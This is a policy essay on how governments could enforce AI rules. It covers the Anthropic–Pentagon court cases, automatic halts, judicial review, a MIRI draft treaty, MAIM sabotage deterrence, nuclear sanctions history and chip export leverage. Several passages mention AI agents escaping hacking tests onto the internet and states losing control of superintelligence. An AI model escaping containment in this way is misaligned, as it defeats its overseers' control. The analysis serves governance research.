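| Law | A military procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
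| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended |
| Main reason for the Pentagon's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Should have come before the action | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion upheld by two judges to one |

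The rulings can partly coexist because the 2018 law is broader than the one Lin interpreted. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The majority replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic shaped each one in training.

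The two courts drew different conclusions about free speech from largely the same events. Lin relied on a statement in a Pentagon memo that the risk had grown when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and on the lack of any recorded supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. Her reading is persuasive for the ban on all business with military contractors, which went far beyond what was needed to protect military systems. The D.C. Circuit's reading is more plausible for the exclusion alone, since a buyer that wants unrestricted use has an ordinary reason to avoid a seller that won't allow it.

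Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. He agrees that courts should still review a decision when the government invokes national security, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

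The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

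#### What this means for a power to halt developers

A government that can halt training runs could use that power to extract concessions unrelated to safety. In this case the Pentagon wanted a developer to remove restrictions that the developer considered necessary for safety. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could also become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Similar caution among developers could hinder an AI authority, which would need them to speak openly about danger.

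The government did all this without an AI regulator, so the case is a weak argument against creating one. It better supports wording laws precisely. Anthropic won under a law about sabotage but lost under one about manipulation for any motive. If a law let officials stop any project posing "a risk to national security", judges would probably defer to them in the same way. A power that applies only when test agents reach the internet would be much harder for an official to misuse.

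A government's dependence on a developer protects that developer from punishment, whether or not it is deserved. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, which made his threat believable. Even so, the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was still preparing to move its classified work to other models. A government that buys from several developers can punish any one of them more credibly, so it also needs firmer limits on when it may do so.

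### Can the law bind a regulator?

#### Penalties that start automatically

Lawmakers can decide on a sanction before anyone knows which company will face it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance. If hacking tests had to stop automatically after any unauthorised internet access, officials would not have to decide whether to impose the stop, and they could not impose it only on companies they disliked.

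In the 1980s American regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open, which increased the eventual losses. To stop such delays, a 1991 law generally requires regulators to close a bank within 90 days once its capital falls below 2% of its assets. The rule did not prevent heavy losses after 2008, partly because a bank's reported capital often falls only after the bank is in trouble. A similar rule for AI would need an earlier signal, and a model reaching the internet from inside a test is a fairly good one.

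A president can still decline to enforce an automatic rule. Congress ordered app stores to stop offering TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it, and set fines of up to $5,000 per user for violations. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the delay until a deal closed a year later.

#### Several enforcers and private lawsuits

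Another authority may step in when a regulator will not act. California and Florida sued OpenAI while the federal government relied on voluntary commitments, and China grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. Outside inspectors can also help when local officials are loyal to local industry. Officials in the Chinese provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported industrial pollution until the central government sent its own inspectors.

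More enforcers also mean more officials who could abuse their powers. The National Rifle Association claimed that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to drop the group because of its gun advocacy. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. New York's new AI office will be part of the same department. A sensible division of powers would let several authorities investigate and seek fines, but require a court's approval for any long halt.

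Private lawsuits do not depend on officials. Under the US Clean Water Act, affected citizens can sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the state could add a similar right for people whose systems an escaped AI agent has entered. Such suits need a plaintiff with a concrete injury, which excludes many near misses, and companies might use them to harass rivals.

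#### Public reasons and fixed terms

The Pentagon justified its actions in the California case only with a four-page memo, written after it had taken two of the three actions. The law required the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures, but the memo did not discuss them. Such gaps would be visible sooner if authorities had to publish their reasons before a sanction takes effect, or within a day in an emergency. They should also have to publish their reasons when they investigate a serious incident and decide to do nothing, because inaction usually leaves no record. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify the content of a decision record but never its existence. They also call an unused, untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact", which is a good reason for an authority to run drills.

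A waiting period before officials can join a developer would reduce their incentive to favour a future employer. Fixed terms help officials resist pressure from ministers, but only if the courts enforce those terms. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended, and that September the Supreme Court let him keep one of them out of office while it considered her case.

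#### Judicial review

Courts are better at stopping a regulator from misusing its powers than at making it use them. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress could reverse that presumption for serious AI incidents by letting a court order the regulator to decide within a set time whether to enforce the law, without telling it what to decide.

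How quickly courts act matters as much as their final ruling in protecting against misuse. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, whereas the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion and took more than six months to rule. A 14-day emergency stop would have expired before either court acted. The law should therefore forbid a second one on the same facts without a judge's approval. Otherwise, an authority could close a project for months with a series of two-week orders.

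## Can sanctions work across borders?

A stop order works within a country because a court can fine or jail people who ignore it. If a government runs the forbidden project itself, or shelters the company that does, no court can force it to stop. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that every member state must apply, but the United States and China, which host most frontier developers, can each veto them. An international ban on some kinds of AI development would therefore hold only if each of these two countries were willing to punish the other, or if neither wanted to break it.

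### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 four researchers at MIRI wrote out such a ban in full. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want countries to stop developing superintelligence until they can build it safely, which might take decades. Their draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
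|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 operations | Free |
| | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| | Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips outside monitored sites | Capacity of more than 16 H100s | Prohibited |

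Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, they need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An unmonitored cluster of that size is big enough for a hobbyist but too slow to break the ban within a useful time. Countries would have 120 days to find and declare every larger cluster.

The ceiling of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and below what several well-known models of 2025 required, so the treaty would end frontier training. Better training methods would weaken these limits. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in about four years a run small enough to need no approval could match one that would be prohibited today. The draft therefore also bans research on more efficient training of general-purpose models and on better AI chips. This ban would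 be the hardest part to enforce, because a few researchers with ordinary computers can make progress on a new method.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. A technical body would track chips and inspect sites. Its director could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council agreed to it.

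#### How the treaty would be enforced

Under the draft, each country would have to punish violators on its own territory. If one government suspects another of a violation, Article XI gives the accused 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can order up to 20 inspections a year in any one country, and the host must open the suspected site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions".

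Article XII defines protective actions as cyberattacks on the project, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, countries must first try other measures, such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A government that takes protective action must announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate. Countries that never joined, or that left after the required 12 months' notice, remain possible targets.

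An inspection and a finding of violation both need the agreement of the whole council, so the United States or China could block either one when it was itself the suspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection of this kind goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The AI treaty's Article XII lets a single country act on "credible evidence" without a vote, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The treaty therefore provides graduated sanctions against a small country, but when one of its two founders suspects the other, it can only ask questions, impose its own sanctions, and then turn to sabotage or force.

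The legal basis for force is also doubtful. Article XII cites the UN Charter's right of self-defence, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. A treaty's members can promise not to retaliate against one another, but they cannot give up the rights of a country that did not join.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The two powers could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently disable the chips, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Governments are usually slow to impose sanctions that also hurt them, and either option would make punishment faster and less harmful to the government imposing it. But it would also let a rival switch off a country's AI during an unrelated crisis, so no defence ministry would accept it easily. Scher and colleagues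 concede that governments currently lack the political will for even the basic version.

### Would states that understand the danger need enforcement?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a treaty would need far less force than this. They accept the usual assumption of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but conclude from it that each country should prefer joint restraint even to winning. If the technology is that powerful, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds, losing control of it could be fatal to its owner, and whoever does control it could overturn democracy at home.

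They illustrate this with the following payoffs for one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. A state would need only slight confidence that its rival will hold back, so inspections could be far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that if leaders on both sides understood the danger of racing, fear of the resulting conflict might be enough to enforce restraint.

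The conclusion depends heavily on the value assigned to racing while the rival holds back, which is 2 here. A government that puts this value at 9 will hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. A government that puts it at 12 will race whatever its rival does, unless it faces a sanction. An expected penalty of 3 would bring the value back down to 9. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he values winning at more than 2.

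Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when informed, self-interested states would still race. In their model a state can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. What each state does depends mainly on how bad it thinks losing control would be compared with the benefit of a safe win:

- If both think it would be bad enough, both pause without needing any agreement.
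- If both fear the rival's victory more, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, which is the situation Katzke and Futerman describe.
- If the two are far enough apart, the leader may pause while the country behind it races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

Inspections are enough only in the third case. When both countries want to race, or only the weaker one does, somebody has to make racing less attractive. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited now but improving, because experts and the public increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. Their evidence is mostly statements and opinion polls, which may not predict what a president or party leadership would do in secret.

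### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to break a moratorium that has no verification or threat of force behind it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they propose a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. This threat is meant to deter states from trying.

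The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper of that name, gives a formula for nuclear deterrence. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where I is what the attack costs, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the probability that the attack destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth at least 910 if π is 0.1, but only about 12 if π is 0.9. Nuclear peace depends on keeping π low. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser has no way to retaliate, so nothing holds the leader back.

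Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that their proposal never relied on retaliation. Under it, rivals would attack before the project succeeded, much as Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the objection about retaliation, but the proposal then depends on sabotage working in time.

There are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. The paper's author had watched war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and the attacks slowed the work but never stopped it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI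 probably won't work*, add that the attacker can also be deterred. In 2018 the United States suggested that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Even if sabotage only delays an AI project, the threat of it might keep the United States or China from dominating the other. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so delaying the leading American project by six months would have erased its lead. Both countries would still have carried on building, so the threat might not prevent either from losing control of what it built.

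Another problem is knowing when to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at large numbers of AI agents doing AI research without human help. Wildeford and Delaney object that a developer can approach such a line gradually, so no single step justifies an attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (2025), questions whether states can reliably see how far their rivals have got. METR's work at Anthropic supports both objections. METR had internal data, but its estimate of the company's speedup still depended heavily on the method, and a foreign intelligence service would know less than METR did.

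Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work even when limits are vague. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never specified what would provoke a nuclear response. But the automation of research is not a single, obvious event like a blackout. MIRI's suggestion to draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or building very large data centres, is more practical because satellites and trade records can reveal both.

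States are also likely to become willing to use force only late. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, but think either might risk it once the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. By then, little time would remain for milder steps. And if developers protect their systems well enough to defeat hackers, only missile strikes remain, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call dangerously unstable.

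Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states against hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as an escalation. Frelinger and Mueller, researchers at the think tank RAND, recommend roughly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little. Their colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. A government cannot fully follow both approaches, because rivals cannot credibly threaten to stop data centres that can survive an attack.

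### What happened to countries that broke nuclear rules?

Nuclear safeguards are the closest thing to a real test of these ideas. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's board can report a violator to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

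| | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of hidden work | August 2002 | 1992 |
| IAEA board finds non-compliance | September 2005 | April 1993 |
| Board reports the case to the Security Council | February 2006 | April 1993 |
| First UN sanctions | December 2006 | October 2006 |
| From evidence to sanctions | 4 years 4 months | About 14 years |

#### Iran

In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors who visited Natanz the following February saw about 160 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Britain, France and Germany then negotiated for more than two years with Iran, which suspended enrichment for part of that time. Iran resumed work in 2005, and the case reached the Security Council in February 2006.

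UN Security Council sanctions did not stop Iran's nuclear programme, and by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. Economic pressure became severe only in 2012, when American and European measures cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half. In 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. By American estimates, the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

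The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later, and from 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%, close to the 90% normally used in weapons. Any AI treaty could face the same problem, because sanctions persuade a government to stop a banned activity only if it believes that stopping will get them lifted.

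On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. In August, Britain, France and Germany started a procedure that restored the UN sanctions a month later. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this, because under the 2015 deal the sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

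The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues could use this mechanism. Penalties would then begin after a credible complaint unless both council members agreed to cancel them. A suspected violator could no longer veto its own penalty, but the treaty still could not make anyone carry the penalty out. Russia and China, for instance, declared the restored sanctions on Iran invalid.

#### North Korea

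Inspectors noticed in 1992 that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration. The IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council only asked it to reconsider. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production for eight years in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. After that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty in January 2003. The UN imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, and the country carried out five more by 2017.

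Iran had much to lose from sanctions because it wanted to sell oil to the world. North Korea traded little, and mostly with China, which feared North Korea's collapse more than its nuclear weapons. A military strike was also very risky because North Korean artillery was within range of Seoul. A major AI power would depend on trade as Iran did, but it would also be able to retaliate, like North Korea.

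The safeguards still achieved something. Iran had not built a bomb by the end of 2025, more than 23 years after the disclosures, and few other countries have tried. But an AI treaty would have less time to work. The first sanctions on Iran came four years and four months after the disclosures. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a run that takes 10^26 operations today, California's threshold, would take fewer than 10^24 after the same delay and fit under the treaty's ceiling.

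### How often do economic sanctions work?

The standard study of economic sanctions, by the economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. The larger 2007 edition found a similar success rate, 34%. Sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases when they sought a modest change of policy, but in 31% when they sought to weaken another country's military potential, an aim closer to stopping a superintelligence project.

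The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five, or about 4% of all the cases. He attributed 18 of the others to force or the threat of it. He judged that the target never gave in in eight, that six were too trivial to count or did not involve economic sanctions in the usual sense, and that the outcome was unclear in three. Hufbauer and colleagues had counted a case as a success if the sender got at least part of what it wanted and sanctions contributed substantially. Pape counted it only if the target conceded and nothing else explained the concession better.

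Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions work alone, although governments usually combine them with other pressure. Whether they work in combination is the more useful question for an AI treaty, since the draft backs its sanctions with military action. Pape's count is a strong argument against relying on trade measures alone. Both counts may also miss cases where the threat of sanctions was enough.

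Few of these cases involved two economies as large as America's and China's. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China matched most of the increase and restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors and weapons. Within about five weeks both had cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points. Each had shown that it could hurt the other but would not accept the damage to its own economy for long. A government deciding whether to break an AI treaty would take both facts into account.

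### Chips as leverage

Advanced chips are a better target than general trade because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the great majority of the most advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and two or three firms make most of the fast memory the chips need. A handful of governments could therefore deny a country new chips without blockading it. This sanction would also target AI development directly, without restricting food or medicine.

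Denying a country new chips works slowly because the country keeps the chips it already has, which remain useful for several years. The denial therefore limits its next projects more than its current one. Cutting off one company's rented computing power is much faster, but it requires the cooperation of the state where the machines are.

Smuggling weakens the sanction further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 1,000 of them can perform 10^24 operations in 29 days. Less than 1% of the median estimate would therefore be enough to break the draft treaty's ceiling, and a lower ceiling would take even fewer chips to break. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services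 could find sites with 10,000 chips but are unsure whether they could find sites with 1,000.

Cutting off a country's supply also gives it a reason to build its own industry. The American official in charge of export controls told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce at most 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine only ASML sells, though it had not yet produced working chips. This kind of leverage is strongest the first time a country uses it. The draft treaty therefore restricts chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Members could usually buy chips from one another, but both powers would have to approve any sale of the equipment.

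#### Chips in exchange for oversight

The same scarcity means that access to chips can be a reward for accepting inspection. The draft treaty lets members buy AI chips and run them at monitored sites, but denies them to non-members by default. A government that wants AI for its hospitals and factories therefore has a reason to join, much as countries accept nuclear inspectors partly to obtain reactor technology.

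A US rule issued in January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, with larger allowances for buyers that met American security requirements. The Trump administration said in May that it would withdraw the rule, days before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is more powerful than the H100, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The announcement included no requirement that buyers let anyone inspect what they trained. Trading access to chips for money leaves the United States with less leverage to secure oversight.

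The offer suits middle-sized countries best. It gives little to the United States, which controls most of the supply, and it will become less valuable to China as Chinese factories improve. Taiwan is another complication, because most of the chips come from there and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the existing arrangement under which Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors even though it is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

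### Developers that move abroad

A company can also try to escape sanctions by leaving the jurisdiction, and distance can protect it well. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition system from photographs on the internet. France, Greece and Italy each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that European law applies to it, and appears to have paid none of these fines.

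The cryptocurrency exchange Binance was easier to reach. It left China soon after its founding in 2017 and for years claimed to have no headquarters. But it served American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking American law and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder served four months in prison, though Trump pardoned him in 2025. A government's reach depends less on where a company is registered than on whether the company needs customers, banks or suppliers in that government's country.

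Frontier developers need all of these, and a lot of electricity. Moving everything abroad would be hard, but they can move the training run. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a data centre project in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about seven times what a cluster of 100,000 chips would draw. If American law forbade a training run at home, a developer with access to such a site could try to do it there.

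Congress could close much of this gap by applying a ban to American companies and citizens wherever they work, as it already does for bribery of foreign officials. The chips in Abu Dhabi also need American export licences, which could require the host to enforce the same limits. If a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, the draft treaty makes each government responsible for stopping its own part.

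A smaller country has fewer such tools. If Britain alone banned large training runs, a developer could train elsewhere and still sell to British customers, unless Britain also shut its market to the resulting model. National rules on safeguards are less likely to drive companies away, because a safeguard such as isolating a hacking test costs far less than moving a research team. A ban on frontier training would give a developer a much stronger reason to leave, but hardly any country outside the United States and China has the electricity, chip supply and political power to host it and ignore pressure from both governments.
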